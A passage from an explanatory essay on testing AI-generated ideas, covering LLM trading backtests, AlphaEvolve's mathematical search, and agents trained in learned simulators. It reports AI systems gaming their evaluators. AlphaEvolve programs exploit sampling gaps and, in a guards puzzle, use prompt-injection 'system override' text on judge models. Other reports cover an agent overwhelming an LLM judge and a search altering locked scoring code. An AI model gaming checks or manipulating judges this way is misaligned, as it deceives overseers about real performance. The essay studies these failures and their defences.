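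- **Subtracting the memory.** Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, compute the model's output twice, once with the financial data and once with only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out what it remembers. They subtract part of the second output from the first, and subtract more on dates where the model is unusually confident. For one of the five models they tested, this cut average returns in 2010–2020 backtests by 67.1 percent. Across eleven models, the correlation between their rankings in those years and in 2025 rose from 0.779 to 0.846, so the old backtests had ranked the models fairly well even where their profits were inflated.
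- **Data after the cutoff.** The model can't have read about these dates if the vendor states the cutoff correctly, but the period is usually short. A fall in performance after the cutoff doesn't prove that the model had been remembering, either, because the market may have changed too.
- **Models trained only on older text.** These allow tests on earlier periods, provided the dates on the training documents are reliable. Few researchers use them.
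- **Live trading.** Nothing can leak from a future that hasn't happened. But each day happens only once, so nobody can rerun the test for a new model, and it takes a long time to learn much. Wang mentions a live benchmark that ran for 50 days. Even a strategy with an excellent Sharpe ratio of 2 would typically be less than one standard error above zero after 50 days.

Masking helps with an agent that makes a new decision each day, but it does little for a taught concept. The central bank's staff can calculate hidden fragility for 2007 using only data from 2007, so their calculation involves no look-ahead. But the AI that proposed the formula was trained on text about the 2008 crisis. It may have chosen the formula because it fits the crises in its training data, in which case every crisis on record was used to choose it. Only a crisis after the model's training cutoff would be a fresh test,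 and there may not have been one.

### What researchers found in 2026

Zhang also examined how often published research guards against these faults. For *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), he fixed the coding rules, five hypotheses and a list of 91 papers on trading with language models before coding began. Language models did the coding, a script checked that each supporting quotation was in the text, and a second coder recoded 18 papers without seeing the first results. Of the 91 papers, 75 had a trading test.

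Half of those tests deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered 12 months. For 51 papers, Zhang could not establish that the test came after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of those (98 percent) used no adequate control for memory. This group excludes the papers known to have tested after the cutoff, so the 98 percent overstates how common the problem is across all the papers. Of all 75 papers, 21 tested after the cutoff, traded live, or used a model trained only on older text.

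Three of Zhang's hypotheses failed. He had expected fewer than 10 percent of papers to report how many strategies they tried, but 40 percent reported a count or a corrected result. In 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a count, though, the count was of repeated runs of a single strategy. Without those 13, 23 percent disclosed their search or corrected for it. The other two hypotheses were about whether short tests and missing costs went with higher Sharpe ratios, and too few papers stated a Sharpe ratio prominently enough to tell. The 91 papers come from one curated collection, and Zhang sells research tools in this field, though he has published the codes and quotations.

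In another review, Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies and found none that corrected for the number of strategies tried. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found that 50 of 80 trading studies reported keeping training and test data in the right time order, and 47 stated their trading costs.

These reviews show that much of the evidence is weak, but they don't establish whether the strategies themselves are weak. Gencay tested that more directly. He had GPT-4.1 compose 100 strategies from a fixed menu of price and volume signals for 453 large American stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts. After 102 logged trials, the threshold was 1.21 and the DSR was 0.86, short of the required 0.95. In 2022–2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It gained 4.7 percent over the four years,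 while holding the stocks gained 40.8 percent. A search with Claude Sonnet 5 also found nothing that passed, and its best strategy lost 29 percent on the held-out years.

The PBO was only 0.01 for the first failure, too low to serve as a warning, because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner still ranked above them. This is the padding problem described earlier, but without any intent to deceive. In a second experiment, on 39 funds covering several asset classes, the PBO was 0.80 before anyone looked at the held-out years, and the agent's best strategy then lost money.

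Gencay's tests are good at rejecting bad rules, but it isn't clear how often they would pass a good one. The only strategies that passed were passive, such as holding an index fund. Trend-following, one of the better-documented effects in finance, gained 55 percent over nine held-out years and still failed. Gencay estimates that a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of held-out data to reach the usual standard of significance, so failing a four-year test is weak evidence against a moderately good rule.

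*MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to evolve trading systems, reports a more favourable result. It compares the evolved strategy's profits with what the best of equally many random draws would have earned, and concludes that luck is unlikely to explain the gains. That comparison accounts for selection, but it would not detect look-ahead.

Wang's benchmark is meant to separate skill from the gains of simply owning stocks. Six small to mid-size models traded shares of 56 large American companies through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. They received each headline only after its publication, chose trades every fifth trading day, and traded at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included. For each of 91 runs, Wang estimated how much of the return came from exposure to the market and to three common investing styles.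 The rest, called alpha, should reflect skill at picking stocks.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. Wang also replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, and decisions made without skill would rank at the 50th. The agents tended to buy companies with good news, but two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines.

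A single run could have detected only a very large alpha, roughly 14 percent a year, so the average over all the runs is better evidence. That average covers only these models with a plain prompt, and stronger models or better instructions might do better. All six models had training cutoffs after 2022, so they could have remembered two of the three periods, yet even the runs with real names and dates showed no significant alpha. Evidently, a model that can recall prices when asked won't necessarily trade on them.

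Wang also tested his own safeguard, a check that replaces everything after a chosen day with random data and confirms that the data given to the agent up to that day stays exactly the same. He planted 48 leaks, and the check caught all of them when he chose days on which the agent made a decision. When he used fixed days instead, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. The central bank would need a similar count for its own tests. The check can't detect what a model has memorized, and the benchmark also includes one form of hindsight by design, because its 56 companies are today's large ones. Holding them equally in 2020 would have earned 40.1 percent, against 17.2 percent for the index fund.

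### When the number of trials is known

A backtest can be strong evidence if people know how many rules were tried and no information leaked. A single worthless rule, written down before anyone looked at the data, has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of reaching the earlier Sharpe ratio of 1.46 over five years. A sound rule with a true ratio of 1.5 would reach it about 54 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore about 950, which makes it very strong evidence. But the best of 1,000 worthless rules would reach 1.46 about 43 percent of the time. If the rule was picked that way, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.25, and the pass is nearly uninformative.

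Firms that trade thousands of times a day can best tell skill from luck, because they gather enough results within months. Testing slower effects takes data from more years or more companies. One of the few findings to pass the tests in Zhang's engine is that stocks with a large share of their trading away from public exchanges tend to do worse over the following days. The finding met a standard he had set in advance, and the effect had the same sign in every calendar year from 2021 to 2026. He presents it as a research finding, not yet as a way to make money.

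These results describe only the conditions in the data. Another of Zhang's campaigns sold insurance against same-day falls in the S&P 500. Before costs, the strategy made money in 95.2 percent of sessions, and most of the profit remained after he removed the effect of a rising market. It lost money on the first day of a sudden shock. That day usually follows a calm one, and he could not predict it. The data contained three such shocks, enough for the strategy to fail his standard. In a calmer period it might well have passed, but it would still have been exposed to the same losses later. Zhang adds that his options data include no bear market like that of 2022, so the backtest doesn't show how much the strategy would lose in one.

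## AlphaEvolve programs that exploited their scoring checks

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by evolving computer programs, produced some bad ideas with excellent scores. Bad ideas should be easier to catch in mathematics than in markets, which offer only one history to test a rule on, because a researcher can often generate as many mathematical test cases as they like and have a computer score each one exactly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues including the mathematician Terence Tao, reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems and describes how it exploited scoring checks as well as what it discovered. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and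 fell short on 8.

### How the programs evolve

The user writes an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve starts from a few simple programs. In each round, it gives some of the better ones to a language model, which rewrites parts of the code with the user's advice in its prompt. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the highest scorers become the starting programs for the next round.

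Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a construction better than the best found so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. In generalizer mode, each program has to produce a construction for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. These programs are closer to a taught concept, because a mathematician may be able to learn a general pattern from reading the code.

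AlphaEvolve's loop keeps whatever scores well, and a program can score well because its construction is good or because the evaluator has a fault. Nothing in the process rewards the language model for misleading anyone. Picking the top scorer also makes the best of a thousand worthless trading rules look skilful, but in AlphaEvolve a program that exploits a fault becomes a parent of new programs, so later rounds can exploit the fault more thoroughly. Tao wrote in a blog post, copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's checking code.

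### A tiling rule for perfect squares

The last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple arrangement for an n × n grid needs 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for the Olympiad grid. The true minimum is:

⌈n + 2√n − 3⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For n = 2025 the formula gives 2,112.

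The researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every n, but their evaluator scored it only on grids whose size n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of these grids. When the researchers ran one such program on every size, it was optimal for some of the other sizes and used too many tiles for the rest. The best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works for every size, and the evaluator gave no higher score for using the general one.

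Someone who learned the tiling rule from this program could test it on new grids whose side length is a perfect square, including ones AlphaEvolve had never tried, and find it optimal every time. They would naturally conclude that they knew how to tile any grid with the fewest tiles. But only 45 of the first 2,025 side lengths are perfect squares. The minimum for a 2026 × 2026 grid is 2,114 tiles, and the learner might well use more and believe that fewer was impossible. A rule that works only for perfect squares passes every test on them, just as the general rule does, so no number of these passes makes it more likely that the learner has the general rule. Testing a few other sizes would probably have exposed the error.

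The program answered the Olympiad's question correctly because 2025 is a perfect square (45²). Whether its rule counts as exploiting the scoring check depends on which grids people want to tile.

Testing more sizes doesn't always help. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime p, with few distinct pairwise sums and few distinct pairwise products. In the best known constructions, the larger of these two counts is about N^(3/2). With p near a billion, AlphaEvolve got slightly below that. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from the modest size of N, about 31,600. They believe the construction resembles an older one whose exponent rises with log log N, which grows extremely slowly, from about 2.3 at this size to only 5.4 at N = 10¹⁰⁰. The advantage might have appeared in every test a computer could run, and the researchers found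 the problem by analysing the construction.

### Gaps between the sample points

In many of the 67 problems, a condition has to hold everywhere, but the evaluators could often check it only at a limited number of points. One problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. The answer is a known curve, and the researchers wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. Each program had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of possible triangles against its share of possible links, joined the points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for a smaller area under the lines.

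AlphaEvolve reached an area smaller than the true curve allows. All 100 points were achievable, but much of the line joining them was not. The true curve is made of arches that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arch runs below it. For example, a network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds of the links must have at least 22.2 percent of the possible triangles. Halfway between these points, at 58.3 percent of the links, the line is at 11.1 percent of the triangles, but the true minimum is 11.9 percent. AlphaEvolve had spaced the points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible.

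The researchers fixed the score using two facts that hold for every network: removing links never creates triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of links. Together these facts limit how high the true curve can be between known points. Once the evaluator used those limits instead of straight lines, no program could score better than the true curve, and the search converged on it. The researchers had noticed the fault because they already knew the answer, and on an open problem they might have mistaken the impossible area for a discovery.

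In the first problem the team attempted, the evaluator approximated an integral numerically. The programs always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that the approximation handled badly, which gave them impossibly high scores. Agents trained in simulators exploit errors in the physics engine in a similar way. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size.

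The evaluator was stricter for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can get around the corners of a corridor. It counted only the small cells of the solid that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey, so it could underestimate the solid's volume but not overestimate it. AlphaEvolve found a solid with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

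### Guards who could be talked round

The researchers also invented a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One is an angel who always tells the truth, one is a devil who always lies, and one is a gatekeeper who answers truthfully only when asked about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Choosing at random earns $70 on average.

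A player can do better by asking a guard whether he would say yes if someone asked him whether the $110 was in a particular place. The devil has to lie about his own lie, so even his answer is right about the money. With such questions, a player can win $110 every time, and AlphaEvolve found such a strategy within minutes. But the cheap language models playing the guards could not reliably answer such convoluted questions, so the perfect strategy earned an average of only $83 across all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

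The search then began rewriting the questions. The language model producing the code wrote that the guards' interpretation was the bottleneck and proposed a prompt injection, which is text designed to override a model's instructions.

| Question to the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The logically sound question | $83 |
| The same question, worded more carefully | $94 |
| A request to answer as if the guard were the angel | $98 |
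| News of a system error that requires the guard to act as the angel | $103 |
| News of a critical system override that makes the guard a truth-teller | $110 |

The winning program does not solve the puzzle, because a devil who followed the rules would answer the last question with a lie. Someone who studied the program would learn a trick for manipulating small language models. With a pass mark of $100, the sound strategy would have failed and the manipulation would have passed. That gives a likelihood ratio of zero, so the scores were worse than uninformative here. Guards that applied the rules exactly would have reversed the result.

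The plan and the questions were in plain English, so anyone who read them could see what the model had done, but the scores alone would have looked like steady progress.

A second game rewarded programs for identifying a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given the answer. The best programs phrased a question so that the model would reveal the function. The researchers then restricted the model to yes or no replies, which stopped the leak, but many of its answers were wrong. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a similar exploit in a benchmark for AI agents. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to approve failures. Adding a style check stopped the exploit.

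### What a formal proof settles

Some of AlphaEvolve's constructions held far beyond the cases used to score them. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be in a finite space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. The evaluator averaged the sizes of each program's sets over many large primes. In three dimensions, one program produced a pattern that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It shows that a Kakeya set needs no more than this many points:

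p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, that is 53 of the space's 125 points. The result slightly refines the best earlier bound. The researchers gave such programs to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived formulas for the sizes of the sets and proved the formulas correct. They compared the formulas with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. In one case they also had another system, AlphaProof, rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

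A proof of this kind covers infinitely many primes, including those nobody will ever test. A large search doesn't weaken a proof the way it weakens a backtest, because a thousand attempts to prove a false statement in Lean should all fail unless the checker has a fault. False statements therefore almost never pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is very large.

But the proof covers only the statement that somebody wrote down. The Kakeya proof gives the size of one set without ruling out a smaller one. A mathematician could prove in Lean that the tiling program is optimal for every grid whose side length is a perfect square, but that would not help with a 2026 × 2026 grid. The central bank could have a flawless proof that hidden fragility predicts losses in a mathematical model of the payment system, and its staff would still have to judge whether real lenders behave like the model. *The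 Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but only in fields that have one.

Formal proof was not always available in mathematics either. Deep Think's argument in four dimensions used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. The argument also gave no exact size to compare with the recorded ones, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

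A surprising score can also result from a mistake by the researchers. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly when a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and they asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out every other case. Its polynomials ruled out slightly less than expected. When the researchers examined them, they realised they had overlooked a requirement that the polynomials' roots add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. Tao, quoted by Google DeepMind (2026), says that quick searches for counterexamples improve mathematicians' intuition and make rigorous proofs easier to find.

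### Redesigned evaluators

Later users have put much of their effort into the evaluator. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a simplified version of an open geometry problem about smoothing out a shape's sharp points and crossings by repeating an operation called blowing up. He wanted a ranking function, a score calculated from the shape's current features that keeps reaching new lows, so that the process has to end. His evaluator required a new low at least once every five steps.

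In the first few runs, programs exploited the scoring checks by using signals that changed with time, such as a count of certain by-products of earlier steps. A function that only tracks elapsed time can decrease as required whatever the shape is like. Bérczi restricted the programs to a fixed list of features and ran each function twice on the same input, rejecting it if the answers differed. The repeat run detects hidden memory and randomness but would miss an input that tracks elapsed time, so he also had to choose the features carefully. Whenever a function passed too easily, he added harder cases.

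Bérczi's original tests covered a much wider range of shapes, and the best function solved only 14 of them. After he narrowed the family, one run produced a function with a perfect score on all 71 test shapes. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, then helped him find a shape outside the test family on which the function went five steps without a new low. He added that shape and other difficult ones, bringing the total to 100, and a new function passed them all. He offers his general claims only as conjectures, which seems right, since the earlier perfect score had looked just as convincing.

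*RAISE* (2026) automates finding hard test cases. While one search evolves programs, another varies the test cases to find ones the programs do badly on, and adds these to the tests. In principle a program's score should be its worst result, but RAISE uses the average because averaging makes the search more stable. A program can therefore still make up for one bad failure with good results on other tests.

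Other changes protect the scoring code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. It reports two exploits of a single gap in its checks, and in round 1,264 of a long run the search altered scoring code that was supposed to be locked. The paper recommends checking the form of every output before scoring it, stating in the prompt which code the model may edit, and having the software reject any other edits. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes programs, evolved with an earlier system, that had copied the pattern of crashes in the visible tests into their code. To prevent this, it keeps further tests out of the programs' reach and restores the scoring files after every change. *AlgoEvo* (2026) discards any run in which the agent scores candidates without going through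 the shared evaluator.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second AI agent reads each program that passes and excludes suspected cheats from the programs used to generate new ones. Otherwise, the descendants of a single cheat with an inflated score can fill the population and make the rest of the search worthless. But the second agent is also a language model, and the guards puzzle suggests that a search could find programs that manipulate it.

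*VeriEvolve* (2026) reports how often bad results still get through. It built evaluators for 30 file-handling tasks before attempting any of them, and tested the evaluators on 141 example outcomes, including 62 near-misses designed to fool them. All 141 verdicts matched those of a separate checker. A weak AI model then attempted the tasks. Before evolution, 8 attempts passed the evaluators, and 6 of these passed the separate checker. Two of the 24 bad attempts had therefore got through, giving a pass a likelihood ratio of 12. After evolution, 21 attempts passed the evaluators but only 18 passed the separate checker, so at least 3 of the 12 bad attempts got through and the ratio was at most 4. With numbers this small, the drop may be chance, though selection pressure would produce the same pattern. With a stronger model, all 30 final attempts passed both checks, leaving no bad attempts to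 measure.

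## Game-playing agents trained inside simulators

AlphaEvolve's evaluators were ordinary code, so the researchers could read and fix them once they suspected a fault. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of an environment to predict what will happen next. An agent can practise on these predictions instead of in the real environment. The simulator is harder to repair than ordinary code because nobody writes its rules, which consist of a million or so numbers fitted to the recordings.

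In an early example, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for the video game Doom without letting it practise in Doom itself. In their task, monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

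### A copy of Doom

They built the copy and trained the agent as follows:

1. A player making random moves played 10,000 games, which the researchers recorded.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current frame, the player's move and its own memory of the game so far.
4. The researchers put a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, into this predicted game. They evolved it by favouring the versions that survived longest.
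5. They then tested the controller in real Doom.

As in real Doom, walls in the learned game blocked the player, fireballs crossed the room, and a hit was fatal. But the learned game did not keep the number of monsters right, and in early experiments the controller found worse faults. In some games it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, and if a fireball began to form, it could move so that the fireball vanished, neither of which is possible in real Doom. The controller also received the second network's memory as an input, which is a little like letting a player read the game engine's internal state, and this made the faults easier to find.

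To fix this, the researchers made the learned game more random. The second network assigns probabilities to possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how the simulator draws from them. At a low temperature, the simulator nearly always picks the most likely frame. Raising the temperature makes unlikely frames more common, so fireballs fly erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason.

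| Temperature in training | Average score in the learned game | Average score in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves, no training | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum, so a high score was almost no evidence of skill at dodging (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The controller had learned nothing about dodging, and in real Doom it did slightly worse than random moves. At 1.15, the tricks no longer worked reliably, so the controller had to learn to dodge. It survived longer in the real game than in the learned one, which was harder. At 1.30, the learned game was so difficult that the controller learned less.

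The controller with the best simulated score did worst in real Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was the best randomness setting only because they tried every controller in the real game. The central bank could add randomness to a simulated financial system too, but it would have no comparable way to decide how much. Randomness also can't supply events that the recordings lack. It helped in Doom because the recordings included fireballs and the network gave them some probability.

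### Why average accuracy is not enough

A simulator with low average error can still be unsafe to optimise against. Suppose it is right in 999 situations out of 1,000 and wrongly predicts that the player is safe in the other. Its average error on recordings of random play will be tiny, because the average weights each situation by how often it occurs in those recordings. But a controller selected for survival in the simulator will head for that situation and stay there, because optimisation moves the agent towards situations where the simulator is wrong in the agent's favour.

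*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes part of this precise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. The paper calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

If the set of policies is large enough, every simulator has such a pair unless it ranks all the policies in their true order or rates them all the same. The theorem doesn't imply that an optimiser will find the pair, or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also includes a planning horizon short enough to be safe under a relaxed definition that tolerates some error.

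Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans after every real step. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual rewards differed little. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robots in simulated video, starts some episodes just before the critical moment so that errors have less time to build up into a false success. The bank can't easily use either method, because its loans will take weeks to have their full effect and it can't take them back after each step.

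A simulator can get better at predicting a robot's movements and still produce worse policies. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a published simulator of a four-legged robot. Policies trained in that simulator could walk when Singh tested them in a separate physics model. He then made 18 copies of the simulator and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Because every copy improved, whether or not its policies could walk, the improvement had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gave no evidence about which copies would produce working policies.

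Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. The ones trained on the published recording had at most 200 seconds of steady trotting to learn from. The robot never fell in that recording, so they had no examples of falling, the outcome that mattered most. The results concern one robot, and Singh built the physics model himself, so real hardware might behave differently. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as real trials do, and letting a policy optimise against the simulator, since this can reveal errors that passive checks miss.

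Hand-written simulators have exploitable faults too. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics engine. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the engine let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

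Testing in the physical world doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the same collection, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal without the capacitors that usually set the frequency. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed stable enough during the two-millisecond scoring period for it to score well. It would presumably have kept passing only while those computers were on.

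### Retraining where the agent goes

In the first version of *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) proposed a loop for harder tasks, in which the agent plays the real game, the simulator learns from those games, the agent trains in the improved simulator, and the cycle repeats. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) tried this kind of loop on a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only in a learned copy of the game, against the real game's built-in opponent.

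At first, longer training made the policy worse. In two runs it rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within a few updates, and this happened repeatedly. Kieto checked which measurements tracked the real wins during one of these runs:

| Measurement | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Reward in the learned game | 0.23 |
| Experience points in the learned game | 0.29 |
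| Deaths in the learned game | 0.16 |
| Towers taken in the learned game | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the policy's choices | −0.37 |
| Kills in the real game | 0.84 |
| Deaths in the real game | 0.82 |

The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the learned game gave too much reward for safely collecting experience and the reward penalised dying. Deaths and wins in the real game therefore both fell, and someone watching only deaths might easily have thought the policy was improving. The high correlations come from one kind of collapse in one game, so they don't show that kills and deaths are a good measure of every policy.

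The simulator predicted about the right number of fallen towers on its original training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's own games. Its forecasts of the heroes' health after 200 time steps were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Retraining it on the policy's newest real games lowered the ratio for towers to 1.16 and cut the error in the heroes' positions by more than half.

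To measure the effect of retraining the simulator, Kieto took a policy that won 53 percent of its games and trained it further in two frozen simulators. Its win rate finished at 49.0 percent in the old simulator and 58.2 percent in the retrained one. The full system also dropped the penalty for dying and discouraged the policy from moving far from the version that had done best in real games. It won 70.2 percent of 600 games that had not been used to make any choices. It played all 600 on the side with the advantage, and it won no games on the other side.

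Keeping those 600 games separate mattered for the same reason as in trading. One earlier policy had won 45 percent of the real games used to choose it, but only 34 percent of new ones. Kieto's method also used a lot of real experience, about 46,000 games, mostly to choose between policies.

Even the retrained simulator had only 42 percent as many hero deaths as the real game and very few of its stuns. The policy rarely used stuns to set up kills, and it lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto infers that a policy's skill in each part of the game is limited by how well the simulator reproduces that part, though he hasn't tested this by changing the simulator. If he is right, a player who learned from this policy would pick up reckless fighting along with some good ideas about towers, and a win rate of 70 percent would not reveal the recklessness.

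### Testing in someone else's simulator

Training a customer-service agent takes many conversations, so developers often have a language model play the customer. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one agent with a simulated customer at a low temperature, which made its replies predictable, and another with a more varied customer. The first agent earned higher rewards and learned faster. Its scores stayed high in tests where the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer on shopping tasks, the agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The second agent had no such drop with either customer and eventually outscored the first with GPT-4.1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent had learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew extra hints from DeepSeek.

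GPT-4.1 is still only a simulated customer, but Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also tested their assistants on 283 people. They trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a more realistic simulator, a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. The first assistant scored 88.5 with the simulator it was trained on, 20 points more than the untrained assistant. With the fine-tuned simulator, its lead was only 12 points. People showed no clear preference for it, choosing it over the untrained assistant 50.6 percent of the time. They preferred the second assistant 58.1 percent of the time.

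The second simulator therefore ranked the assistants correctly, but it still showed an improvement in the first one that people didn't notice, possibly because language models graded the conversations with both simulators. Changing the simulated user wouldn't have fixed any fault in the grading. The human study also covered only writing tasks. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests its agents with nine simulated users and finds the same ordering with all nine, so the gains probably don't depend on one simulator's quirks, though they could depend on a quirk that all nine share.

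### When there is no real data

The central bank can test Friday's plan in a second simulator, though it can't retrain its own simulator on the plan's results. Suppose sound concepts pass this test 90 percent of the time and gamed ones pass 20 percent of the time, because the two simulators have different faults. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 4.5, enough to raise the staff's confidence in hidden fragility from 80 to 95 percent. But if half of the gamed concepts rely on an assumption built into both simulators, that half will always pass, which raises the pass rate for gamed concepts to 60 percent. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and a pass raises the staff's confidence to only 86 percent. The bank should therefore get the second simulator from people who used other data and another theory of how banks fail, and be wary of one written by a language model that may share the teacher's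 assumptions.

The staff could also study how a plan succeeds, just as anyone watching the learned Doom could see fireballs disappear. They could use an optimiser to search for the plan with the best simulated result, however odd, and then trace the payments. If the plan works because simulated depositors never withdraw money from a clearing firm, the staff have found a fault in the simulator, like the Doom monsters that never shoot. This depends on the staff recognising impossible behaviour, which is harder in a kind of crisis that nobody has lived through.

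The bank may still be able to get some real data by making a small loan to one clearing firm on Wednesday and comparing the payments that follow with the simulator's forecast. This would test the simulator on one of the relevant firms in the week of the decision, whereas most of its training data would come from calmer times or other crises. A badly wrong forecast would be a good reason to distrust the simulator on Friday, but a correct one would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a dozen large loans made at once could have effects that a single small loan would not reveal.

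## Simulations of society and science written by language models

The central bank could ask the AI that taught it the concept of hidden fragility to build the simulated payment system as well. Language models can write the code for such a simulator and play the people in it. But then the AI that proposed the concept would also control the test. Even without bad intent, it could shape the result through the assumptions it builds in, the way the simulated people behave, and the outcomes it reports. If its training inclines it to treat clearing firms as the weak point of a payment system, it will probably write a simulation in which they are.

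### An assumption shared by the concept and the simulator

Suppose the AI calculates hidden fragility like this:

hidden fragility = daily payments through the firm × share that customers could not reroute if it failed

It assumes that customers of a failed clearing firm could reroute none of their payments, while customers of a failed large bank could reroute 80 percent. It then writes a simulator that uses these same two shares, shuts down one firm at a time, and adds up the payments that don't arrive.

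| | Daily payments | Assumed share stuck | Hidden fragility | Simulated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing firm | 40 billion | 100% | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Large bank | 100 billion | 20% | 20 billion | 20 billion |

The simulation's results match the concept perfectly, but they would have matched just as well with any other shares. Sound and gamed versions of the measure both pass every time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1. If rival clearing firms could actually take over 70 percent of the failed firm's payments, its failure would stop payments worth 12 billion, less than the bank's 20 billion, and the rescue loans would go to the wrong place. Adding ten thousand simulated customers and random noise would make the test look more thorough, but the averages would still be 40 and 20.

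### People played by a language model

Since the 1970s, social scientists have used agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules, to study the patterns that emerge. Critics complained that the rules made people too simple and that researchers seldom checked the models against real data. Language models seem to solve the first problem because they can play people who remember, argue and change their minds. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers to see how researchers had dealt with the second.

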